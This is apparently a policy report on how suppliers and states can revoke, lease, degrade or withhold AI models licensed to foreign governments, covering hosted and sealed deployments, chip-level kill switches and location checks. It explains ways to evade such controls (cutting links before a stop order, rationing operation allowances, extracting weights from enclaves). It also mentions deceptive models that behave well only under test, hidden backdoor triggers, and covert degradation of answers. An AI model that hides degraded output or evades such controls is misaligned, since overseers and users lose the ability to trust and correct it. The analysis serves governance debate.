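# Revocable AI Model Licences to Foreign Governments: Leverage and Safety Control

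## What a revocable model licence is

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The outage lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), and affected government users in allied countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that these users had no warning and no remedy under their contracts.

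A revocable model licence is permission to use an AI model that the supplier or its home state can end or narrow after the customer has come to depend on it. Many governments have little choice but to accept one. Roughly nine-tenths of the computing power behind the leading systems is in American or Chinese hands, Woodward and Rogoyski note, and the cost of keeping up with the best models grows by a factor of between two and three and a half each year. An export licence, by contrast, is permission that a company needs from its own government before it may supply a foreigner. The June order worked by suddenly requiring an export licence.

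### How a government receives a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run a copy, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Training sets the weights, and running the model, which engineers call inference, uses them to compute a reply to a user's text without changing them. A copy therefore keeps working without its maker's help, as long as someone provides chips and electricity. That can be difficult for a model as large as Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 and which has 2.8 trillion weights. What a supplier can later take back depends mostly on where the file is stored and who can read it.

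Under hosted access, the usual commercial arrangement, the model runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. The customer sends requests over a network and gets answers back, but the weights never leave the host. Every request needs the host's cooperation, which is why Anthropic could cut off access worldwide within hours.

A sealed deployment puts the model on the customer's own premises in encrypted form. The machines there can run it only with a cryptographic key, which the supplier or a third party can refuse to renew. Google sells products with some of these features. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes Gemini, the company's main model family, running on dedicated hardware that Google manages and that connects to the customer's local network. Google Cloud also offers its on-premises models with confidential computing,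 a hardware feature that protects data even while the processor works on it. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singaporean state agencies among the early adopters of on-premises Gemini.

An air-gapped deployment runs on a network with no outside connection, so the supplier cannot reach it. Google Cloud (2025) announced in November 2025 that NATO's communications agency had bought an air-gapped system for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. The product includes Gemini, Breaking Defense reported. The customer hosts and manages the system, which needs no link to Google to keep working, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. A supplier can still deliver encrypted weights to an air-gapped site, but it cannot send instructions afterwards.

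An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives this as the main reason for governments to prefer such models, arguing that vendor policy cannot withdraw them and that a state can adapt them on classified data without involving a vendor. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) is more cautious about how much control the weights alone confer, partly because an organisation cannot easily judge whether a model trained by someone else behaves in line with the organisation's values. Choosing an open-weight model also means giving up some capability. In July 2026, British and American government testers ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models.

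### What a supplier can do to a customer

The bluntest act is suspension, which stops all use of the model. Degradation deliberately reduces the model's speed, quality or permitted functions while keeping it running. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for handling incidents with models already on the market, lists many ways a developer can degrade a model it hosts. The developer can cap the number of prompts per hour, reduce the amount of text the model can consider at once, filter its answers, or block its use of outside tools. It can also apply any of these limits to one group of users and exempt another. The framework is about misuse and accidents, but the same controls would work just as well if the user were a foreign ministry.

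A supplier can also leave the model running but withhold updates, meaning corrections to what the customer already has: repaired safeguards, fixes to the surrounding software, and improved versions under the same licence. The word "update" is slightly misleading here. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California took it as undisputed that Claude models cannot receive updates as conventional software does. Anthropic has to train a new model and replace the old one. A customer without updates keeps a model that works exactly as it did when delivered, including any known faults.

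Withholding the next model means refusing the customer a more capable successor. The customer loses nothing on the first day but falls further behind with every release that its rivals receive. US policy on this is unclear. The Trump administration has not published its framework for government access to new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as an unknown whether the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments. China cannot recall the open-weight models that its companies have released, but it too could restrict later generations. Woodward and Rogoyski raise this risk for states that treat Chinese models as insurance against American pressure.

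Suspending or degrading a model requires access to it while it is in use. Withholding only requires the supplier to stop delivering, so no form of delivery protects a customer against it.

### Right, legal power and ability

People arguing about AI "kill switches" often confuse three kinds of power. A contractual right to revoke lets the supplier end or restrict use without breaching the agreement. The legal power to order revocation lets a state compel a company to cut off a customer, regardless of the contract's terms. Technical ability is the means to stop the model or change it.

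A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, shows that a developer can set contractual limits on a model without having the technical means to enforce them. The customer was the company's own government, but the mechanics would be the same for a foreign one. The Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, under a usage policy that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, partly on the ground that the company might disable or alter Claude during military operations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had any means to do so. It called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company could not enforce technologically. Anthropic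 could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was in place. Claude Gov did include a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not intervene. Anthropic also had contractual limits on the ordinary commercial version of Claude, but there its safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes block it.

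A developer may also be able to restrict a model's use where no contract gives it that power. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported on a May 2026 appeal hearing where the concern came up that the software might contain "red line" restrictions unknown to the government. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. That answer addresses changes after delivery better than limits built in beforehand. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) places the company's influence over its models before operational deployment. The government does test each model before approving it, and the district court observed that nothing in the official record explained why such tests would miss a hidden bias. The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, but in September a federal appeals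 court denied the company's petitions against a parallel designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had only legal power. It was not a party to Anthropic's customer contracts and did not run the company's servers, so it needed Anthropic to act. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) shows that the company complied with the order even though it thought the order was mistaken. If the models had been running on air-gapped machines abroad, Anthropic could not have suspended access remotely.

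In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence without any such order. It had found evidence supporting parts of a newspaper report on the surveillance of Palestinian civilians. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, cited its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and did not mention an instruction from any government. Microsoft had the contractual right to disable the services and, because it hosted them, the technical ability to do so.

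### The parties and their powers

The table shows which of four parties has the technical ability to carry out each act. The developer trains the model. The cloud host owns the servers on which a hosted model runs, and may also be the developer, as Google is for Gemini. The supplier state is the country whose law binds the developer, in practice the United States or China. The customer government uses the model under licence.

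| Form of delivery | Suspension | Degradation | Withholding updates | Withholding the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Developer or cloud host, at once | Developer or cloud host, at once | Developer or cloud host | Developer |
| Sealed deployment | Whoever renews the keys, once the current key expires | Developer or host, if it still manages the equipment | Developer | Developer |
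| Air-gapped deployment | Customer government only, unless the developer built in an expiry date | Customer government only, unless the developer built in limits | Developer | Developer |
| Open weights on the customer's own machines | Customer government only | Customer government only | Developer, though the customer or others can make their own improvements | Developer, by not publishing it |
| Open weights on rented servers | Cloud host, for that service but not for other copies | Cloud host, for that service | As above | As above |

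The supplier state does not appear in the table because it operates no switch. Its legal power extends to whatever the companies under its jurisdiction can do, which means all four acts for a hosted customer and usually only the last two for a customer behind an air gap. The bottom row covers a government that downloads an open-weight model and runs it in a foreign company's data centre. That government no longer depends on the developer, but it does depend on the host, though it can move its copy if it has somewhere else to run it.

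### Safety and leverage

Safety is one of two different reasons for wanting this power. *Deployment Corrections* argues that tests before release will not find every danger, because the methods are immature, misuse takes forms that testers did not expect, and a deceptive model might behave well only while it detects a test. People also find ways to make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to new tools. The paper therefore recommends that developers keep the capacity to restrict a model quickly, for some users or for all. It also concedes that a shutdown can do serious harm, including deaths in some industries, and that developers will find it harder to order one as more customers depend on the model.

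The other reason is leverage, the use of a possible cut-off to obtain something from the customer. Woodward and Rogoyski apply to AI the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea that states at the hubs of global networks can coerce others by threatening to exclude them. A safety switch reassures a customer most when its conditions are narrow and public, because a government that keeps to them then has little to fear. A bargaining threat, by contrast, has to extend to matters unrelated to the model's dangers, such as trade or military policy. Both rely on the same ability to cut off access, so the customer may be unable to tell which purpose a given cut-off serves. Even Anthropic reported that the June letter contained no specific details of the national-security concern.

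Opinions differ on whether anyone should have the power to revoke a government's access to an AI model and, if so, who could hold it responsibly and under what limits. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) presents arguments for and against giving it to the developer. The developer often knows more than its customers about a model's capabilities and warning signs, but it does not bear the full effects of its decision on the people using the model, which the paper calls "authority without consequence". Anthropic objected to the June order but said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* would leave no vendor able to withdraw a government's model.

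## How a supplier can switch off a model in another country

A supplier can switch off a model in another country by withholding something the model needs to run. It can block the customer's requests to a hosted model or withhold the decryption key for an encrypted one. Engineers have also proposed chips that stop working without a current licence. A supplier usually has no such control over an air-gapped copy or open weights.

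### Hosted access

Each request to a hosted model includes a credential that identifies the paying account. The server runs the model only after checking the credential and confirming that the account may use that model. An account block cancels one customer's credentials. For a foreign ministry with its own contract, this takes minutes and affects nobody else. A region block rejects requests from certain countries, usually identified by network address or billing details. A model-level block withdraws one model from all customers. Some customers buy access through a cloud company instead of the developer. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* advertises the company's models on all the major cloud platforms. The cloud company then holds the customer's account, so the developer needs its help to block a single customer.

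These controls do not sort people by nationality. A region block would let through a French engineer working in Texas and stop an American diplomat in Paris, and either could disguise their location by routing the connection through another country. The account record of a bank or university shows who pays, but not the citizenship of the employee using the model. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Because these controls could not single those people out, the order ended in a model-level block, although it did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic kept its other models available.

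Companies could collect the missing information about users' nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider internal controls for establishing it. With such records, a later order could cut off only foreign users, which would make it easier to issue. Identity checks have limits, however. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of hardware controls, discusses a Biden-era executive order, since revoked, that required American cloud providers to verify foreign customers. Customers could avoid the checks by moving to providers in less regulated countries, and the checks did not apply to machines on a customer's own premises.

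### Sealed deployment

In a sealed deployment, only a protected part of the customer's hardware, called a trusted execution environment, can decrypt the weights. The processor encrypts its memory with keys kept out of the operating system, so even an administrator with full control of the ordinary software cannot copy the weights out. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent Nvidia hardware extends this protection to the GPUs, which do most of a model's arithmetic, and encrypts the connections between them.

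The supplier sends the key only after a process called remote attestation provides evidence that the protected area is genuine and is running the expected software. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the steps. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and no software can read it. When the machine starts, the hardware computes and signs a fingerprint of the software it is loading. An attestation service compares this signed report, and a similar one from the main processor, with a list of known-good versions. If both reports match the list, the supplier can release the decryption key into the protected area, which unlocks the weights and starts the model. Altered software has a different fingerprint, so it gets no key. In Nvidia's test of an open-weight model with 397 billion weights, the protection reduced output per second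 by between 1 and 7.5 per cent, depending on the load.

*Amulet* (2025) describes a prototype that applies the same sequence to ordinary devices whose GPU has no protection. The protected processor decrypts the model, scrambles the weights and passes only the scrambled version to the GPU. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to a single device, so that a customer could not move them to another.

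Attestation alone does not let the supplier switch off a running model. According to Nvidia, attestation is typically a one-time check at start-up. After that, the model runs until someone restarts the machine, and the customer decides when that happens. To revoke access sooner, the supplier has to issue a lease, a permission that expires after a fixed period unless the machine passes attestation again. The supplier can then revoke access by declining to renew the lease, without sending any message to the customer's machine. The model stops when the lease runs out.

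Google already sells something close to this. Its connected on-premises version of Gemini runs in protected virtual machines on a Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. The customer buys and maintains the server, while Google supplies and manages the software, according to Google's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. A Google technician has to install the system on site. The server then constantly exchanges signals, called a heartbeat, with Google over the internet. Google's technical documentation states that if the heartbeat stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines shut down until it resumes. The same page lists one supported model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is older and smaller than others in the family. Google describes the heartbeat as a way to ensure the security and integrity of the software, but the model would also stop if Google chose not to respond.

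The customer needs Intel's cooperation as well as Google's, because the attestation runs on Intel's services and the customer must hold an Intel subscription and give Google the credentials. Where a product relies on Nvidia's attestation instead, Nvidia runs the service that passes or fails a device and another that reports whether its security certificates are valid or revoked, according to Nvidia's terms of September 2026. Nvidia also offers software that stores these answers locally. A site using it can check its chips without contacting Nvidia every time, but it learns of a revocation only when it refreshes the stored copy. A government running a sealed American model may therefore depend on one or two chipmakers as well as the developer, and US law binds all of them.

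Some "sovereign" cloud services let customers hold their own encryption keys, which protects their data but does not prevent the supplier from cutting off the service. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft service that lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and withdraw access at any time, making their data unreadable to Microsoft.

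### How long the lease should last

Suppose a lease lasts 72 hours and the machine renews it every 24 hours, restoring the full 72 each time. If the supplier decides to revoke the lease, the model will run for another 72 hours if the machine has just renewed it, or 48 if the next renewal was about to happen. The same range applies when the customer's link fails for an unrelated reason, so the customer can be sure of only 48 hours of operation.

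More generally, if a lease lasts for L and is renewed every R, the model can run for up to L after the supplier decides to revoke it, and the customer can count on it running for at least L − R without a connection. R must be shorter than L, and in the table it is always a third of L.

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest the model can run after a decision to revoke | Operation the customer is sure of if its link fails |
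|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | 2 hours | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 72 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours | 48 hours |
| 90 days | 30 days | 90 days | 60 days |

With a 2-hour lease, a supplier that discovers misuse can stop the model within two hours. But a network fault lasting an hour and a half could also stop it, so a ministry that used the model for daily work would need a fallback, meaning a model and computing capacity it could still use after a cut-off. The 90-day lease gives the customer at least two months to repair the link or move its work to the fallback. It is nearly useless in an emergency, because a customer that the supplier no longer trusts may keep the model for three more months.

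Renewing the lease more often helps the customer with little disadvantage to the supplier. If the machine renewed its 72-hour lease every hour, the customer could count on 71 hours offline, and the supplier would still wait at most 72 hours for the model to stop. The average wait would rise from 60 hours to 71.5. But no renewal schedule can keep the model running through an outage longer than the supplier is prepared to wait, because the machine cannot distinguish a refusal to renew from a cut cable. The supplier could send a signed order to stop immediately, but a customer who expected one could unplug the cable first and use the model until the lease expired.

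Existing products differ widely in how long they run without a connection. Google's sealed Gemini runs for about 30 minutes, a limit that applies to supplier and customer alike. Google's *Survivability mode* states that other software on the same kind of cluster runs for up to 7 days, so the half-hour limit comes from the model, not the equipment. Microsoft supports up to 30 days offline for one of its on-premises systems, because the security certificates last 30 days. After that the cluster may stop working, and the customer may have to delete and reinstall it. Azure Local, the underlying platform, loses some functions after 30 days without contact, but Microsoft states that existing virtual machines continue to run normally. Neither Microsoft system is a sealed AI model, but Azure Local suggests a milder form of expiry, in which a lapsed lease would prevent new installations without interrupting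 current work.

All these periods apply only while the power stays on. If a machine in a disconnected Google cluster restarts, by default it cannot rejoin the cluster until the connection returns, because it cannot refresh its authentication key. Google lets customers set a period in advance during which offline restarts are allowed. A government negotiating a lease would want to ask about restarts as well as how long the system can run offline, since a war or storm that cuts the data link is likely to cut the electricity too.

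### Licences and location checks in the chips

A supplier state could also disable the chips that run a model, which in principle would stop any model on them, including one with open weights. Most designs for doing this have not been built.

Nvidia already sells GPU software that slows and then stops AI work on a customer's own premises if the customer's machines cannot obtain a licence. The software divides a physical GPU into several virtual ones, and each virtual machine has to get a licence from a licence server over the network. Without one, performance falls in stages, and after 24 hours, according to Nvidia's documentation, the virtual GPU can no longer run CUDA, the Nvidia programming platform on which most AI software depends. Nvidia built this licensing system to collect fees, and it controls the virtual GPUs but not the chip underneath.

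*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes licences in the form of cryptographic keys that unlock a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator obtains another licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that a firmware update could add a basic version of this licensing to some existing chips within a year. The chips would need fairly common security features, such as protection against reinstalling older firmware. However, a sophisticated physical attack might defeat the firmware version, because an attacker would need to find only a few points of failure.

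*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each new chip. Each circuit controls a minor but necessary operation, such as routing data. The circuit generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises use of the chip, who signs it and returns it as a licence valid only for that number. The licence adds to an allowance stored in the circuit. Each use of the operation subtracts one, and at zero the circuit blocks it. An attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Ten thousand circuits would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100. The design needs no "off" signal, which Petrie considers unreliable for chips that may be shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

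If a lease counts operations instead of hours, a government expecting a cut-off could make its allowance last longer by rationing use. An allowance that covers 72 hours at full load lasts 30 days at a tenth of that load, so the supplier would not know when the chips would stop. In Petrie's design, a power cut would stop the chips sooner, because the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip restarts.

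A more ambitious scheme, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would place a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check the chip's work against agreed rules. Nobody has put such a device into production. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, presents the scheme partly as a tool for international agreements. Its companion volume, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers retrofits and firmware changes as well as new chips. If governments could agree on the rules beforehand, the hardware would restrict particular uses without depending on one state's continuing permission.

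Location checks are closer to being used. In the most common design, servers at known locations send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. Nvidia has built optional software that works this way, using the confidential-computing features of its chips, as The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported. The company presents it as a tool for managing large numbers of chips, not as a kill switch, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such checks are affordable and would give investigators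 leads, but have significant shortcomings that have been neglected in the debate. It recommends that a certified third party run the servers. A location check does not turn anything off, but it could become a condition for renewing a lease.

The US Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make a check of this kind compulsory for exported chips. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) that August required a mechanism permitting location verification. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser and counts periodic site inspections as a security mechanism (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating whether to include the act in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the tracking requirements "new,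 untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, told an interviewer that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays the interview and adds that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

The clause that supporters of the Chip Security Act cite as a ban on kill switches only prevents the bill from being read as requiring them. As quoted in CAIS Action Fund's paper *The Chip Security Act*, the clause covers mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A manufacturer could still choose to add one, and a later law could require one, so a foreign buyer who wants a guarantee would have to find it elsewhere.

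### How a switch can fail

The most serious failure for the supplier is losing the weights. Hardware makers designed trusted execution environments mainly to resist software attacks, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, and the commercial products depend on cooperation between chipmakers and cloud operators. In a sealed deployment abroad, the customer controls the building and holds the machine for years. Petrie designs chiefly against a well-funded private group and treats a state with physical access as the more ambitious case, but here the customer is a foreign government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that a production system needs to protect prompts and answers as well as run the model in a secure enclave. If a customer extracts the weights once, refusing to renew the lease won't stop it from using the model, because the copy will run on other machines. The supplier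 may never find out how many copies exist. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that even when only a limited group has received the weights, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody has copied them further.

The obvious danger for the customer is losing the link when it most needs the model. War can sever cables and jam satellites, and a government under attack could then use the model only until its lease expired. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with emergency routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. A courier is realistic for a 72-hour lease, but there would be no time to send one for a product that shuts down after 30 minutes.

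A model can also be switched off by mistake. The faults that Google lists as reasons for a cluster to lose contact are mostly routine, including a misconfigured firewall and a faulty update from Google itself. Cirrascale, an American cloud company, sells a disconnected Gemini appliance that shuts down and records a violation if it detects tampering with its protections. The machine must then be returned to Cirrascale, Dell or Google, its chief executive told VentureBeat (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). A false alarm at an embassy or a remote base could therefore put the machine out of use for as long as shipping takes.

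An enemy could also gain control of the switch. Someone who steals the keys that sign licences can issue as many as they like, and the supplier can no longer cut anyone off. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable all the machines. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign together. Joint signing protects against a single thief, but it also requires more than one party to remain willing to serve the customer. For example, if renewal needs two of three key-holders, the model stops when any two refuse.

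Opponents of the Chip Security Act make a similar argument about location checks. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the checks would weaken the systems of allied countries that rely on American chips. This warning applies more strongly to an off-switch, because an intruder who took over a licensing service could stop all of a country's models at once, while one who took over a location service could find the chips and falsify their records. Even if the switch were perfectly secure, the supplier could still use it against the customer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the main objection to remote disabling political rather than technical, because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will refuse to accept.

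### Copies without a switch, and how to check

An air gap blocks a supplier's remote commands but doesn't stop a timer already built into the product, so the customer has to check how the product was built. Google describes its main air-gapped system as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity", which suggests that it doesn't rely on a lease that expires. Axios reported that Anthropic told a federal appeals court it has no kill switch for models the Pentagon has deployed.

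Other disconnected products keep the supplier involved. Microsoft offers a fully disconnected version of its on-premises platform, but customers must show a business need and wait up to ten business days for approval. A critic in Computer Weekly objected that military and intelligence buyers could obtain it only with Microsoft's consent. But Microsoft decides before the purchase, when a refusal does much less harm than it would after a ministry had come to rely on the system.

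The Cirrascale appliance falls somewhere between a sealed deployment and an air-gapped one. Cirrascale sells it in connected and fully air-gapped forms. The weights exist only in the machine's temporary memory, so they are lost when the power goes off. Customers get new versions of Gemini through a brief private connection to Google or, if they can never connect, through a replacement server. A government buying one should ask how the machine reloads the model after a power cut, because if reloading requires Google's agreement, Google could refuse.

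The simplest test for a hidden switch is to disconnect the machine and watch whether it keeps running. A month of normal operation rules out a 72-hour lease but not a 90-day one. Setting the clock forward on a test machine will expose an expiry date that relies on that clock, but not one that relies on a separate clock inside the protected hardware or on a count of operations. Reading the source code would settle much more, but in a sealed product the encryption that stops a customer from copying the weights also stops it from inspecting them. If the supplier publishes the code that surrounds the model, the customer too can use attestation, to confirm that its machine is running that code and no other. Hardware is harder to examine. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips to find unauthorised changes, but few governments have the laboratories to do this.

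Open weights are easier to check. Modern file formats for weights hold only numbers, so they can't include a program that shuts the model down on a set date, and the customer can run the weights with software it has compiled itself. Training could still have produced a model that behaves badly in response to a hidden trigger, and no test can fully rule that out, but such a model would give worse answers rather than stop running. The customer still depends on the equipment that runs the model. If a government ran its open-weight fallback on Nvidia's virtual GPUs, the model would stop within about a day of the GPU licence lapsing, even though nobody could recall the weights.

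## Degrading a model and withholding updates

A supplier can degrade a model without shutting it off by slowing it down, limiting requests, removing functions or rerouting work to a weaker model. It can also let the customer's model fall out of date by withholding security fixes or the next model. These measures differ in how quickly they affect the customer, how easily the customer can detect them and how far the supplier can reverse them.

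### Five ways to weaken a service

A rate limit caps the number of requests a customer can send in a given period. A ministry that uses the model to draft letters may never reach the cap, but a security agency checking millions of lines of government code for flaws might need weeks for a job that used to take days.

A supplier can disable one use of a service by removing a function and leave the rest running. This happened to a military customer in October 2026, though the product was a satellite link, not an AI model. Ukrainian drone crews found that SpaceX's military communications service disconnected above about 160 kilometres an hour, a speed too slow for intercepting Russian attack aircraft. Kauffmann (2026), in *Ukraine Just Exposed the Weakness in Canada's F-35 Gamble*, relays the Associated Press's account of Ukrainian officials negotiating with both SpaceX and the Pentagon to restore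 the connection. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits, and Trump denied ordering this one. Marinero (2026), in *The F-35's Software Dependencies*, adds that Musk later accused Ukraine of violating the terms of service. The crews noticed the limit as soon as they flew but could not tell who had imposed it or why.

Anthropic already reroutes some requests from all its public customers to weaker models for safety reasons. Small AI systems called classifiers check every request to its Fable models. They pass requests for offensive hacking techniques, and many requests about biology, to a less capable Opus model. Anthropic tells users that Fable can still help with routine cybersecurity but that they should expect frequent rerouting. Customers can see each refusal, and Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* shows the server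 returning the category of the refused request and the name of the model to use instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that, for its Opus models, the company also considers "account trust signals" to block fewer legitimate requests. A system that adjusts its checks by account could presumably apply stricter ones to a particular government.

Withholding the next model from some customers is also ordinary commercial practice. *Behold Mythos!* reported that when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June 2026, it offered the model only to selected partners and sold Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to the public.

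| Act | When the customer feels it | Whether the customer can detect it | How far the supplier can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Within minutes, if its use reaches the cap | Yes, from error messages | Fully, within minutes |
| Removing a function | At once, in work that needs the function | Yes, if requests fail openly | Fully, within minutes |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | At once, mostly on hard tasks | Yes if declared, otherwise only by testing | Fully, within minutes, though the customer may have acted on poor answers |
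| Refusing security fixes | When someone exploits a flaw that the fix would have closed | Only if the supplier tells other customers about the fix | It can deliver the fix later, but cannot undo an attack |
| Refusing the next model | Over months | Yes, because suppliers announce new models | At once for hosted access, or after installation and testing on the customer's premises |

### How a frozen model falls behind

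Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a customer has the best available model when its supplier stops delivering new ones, the expected gap at that rate is about 7 points after six months, 14 after a year and 28 after two. The real gap grows in jumps, because it changes only when a developer releases a better model.

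Scores rose faster than this in the second half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on its release on 9 June. Epoch AI's trend line predicted a best score of 168 by mid-November, with a 90 per cent chance of a result between 164 and 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. A government frozen on Fable 5 would have been 11.5 points behind after five months, about twice the 6 points the trend predicted. One release is not enough to establish a new trend, but 14 points a year may now be an underestimate.

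How much a capability gap matters depends on the task. Fable 5 scored 88 per cent on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored less than 10 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The two models are 12.5 index points apart, or about eleven months of progress at the usual rate. On tasks at the limit of what models can do, a model frozen for a year can fail at almost everything that a rival's model gets right.

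Much of cyber defence consists of such tasks, because a defender has to find a flaw before an attacker with a newer model does. Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, scored 157.3 in July, about 5 points behind Fable 5, but it completed only about 60 per cent as many steps as the leading American models in the simulated attack described earlier. A lag of four or five months may therefore be enough to matter for cyber defence. The evidence is thin, because the tests measured attack and covered few models. But a security team can use a model to rehearse the later steps of an attack on its own network only if the model can carry them out.

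Withholding updates leaves routine work largely unaffected. A model that no longer receives updates can still translate cables, summarise reports and answer questions about benefits with the same accuracy as when it was supplied. Its knowledge becomes outdated, but staff can include recent documents with their questions.

Open-weight models also limit the harm that withholding updates can do. If they kept improving by 14 points a year, the best of them would overtake a frozen Fable 5 between four and five months after Kimi K3's release. A government with enough computing power could then switch, and if it was refused the next American model, it would trail the best American models by as much as the best open-weight models do, instead of falling further behind every year.

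### Declared and secret degradation

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 inadvertently showed how customers react to secret degradation. The model had a safeguard that deliberately made its answers less effective, without telling the user, when requests concerned developing frontier AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard affected 0.03 per cent of traffic. AI researchers began objecting within hours of the launch. By the next day, 10 June, the company had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

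Anthropic gave a safety argument for secrecy in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower and catch fewer innocent requests. Users who are openly refused can reword a request until it works, but they may not realise there is anything to get around if they get a subtly poor answer. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

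The argument for secrecy is weaker still when the customer is a government. An analyst can turn to another tool or a colleague if the model openly refuses to analyse a suspected intrusion, but may tell a minister that the network is clean if the model secretly gives a worse analysis. Secret degradation also gives the supplier no bargaining power, because the customer does not know that it is under pressure or how to end that pressure.

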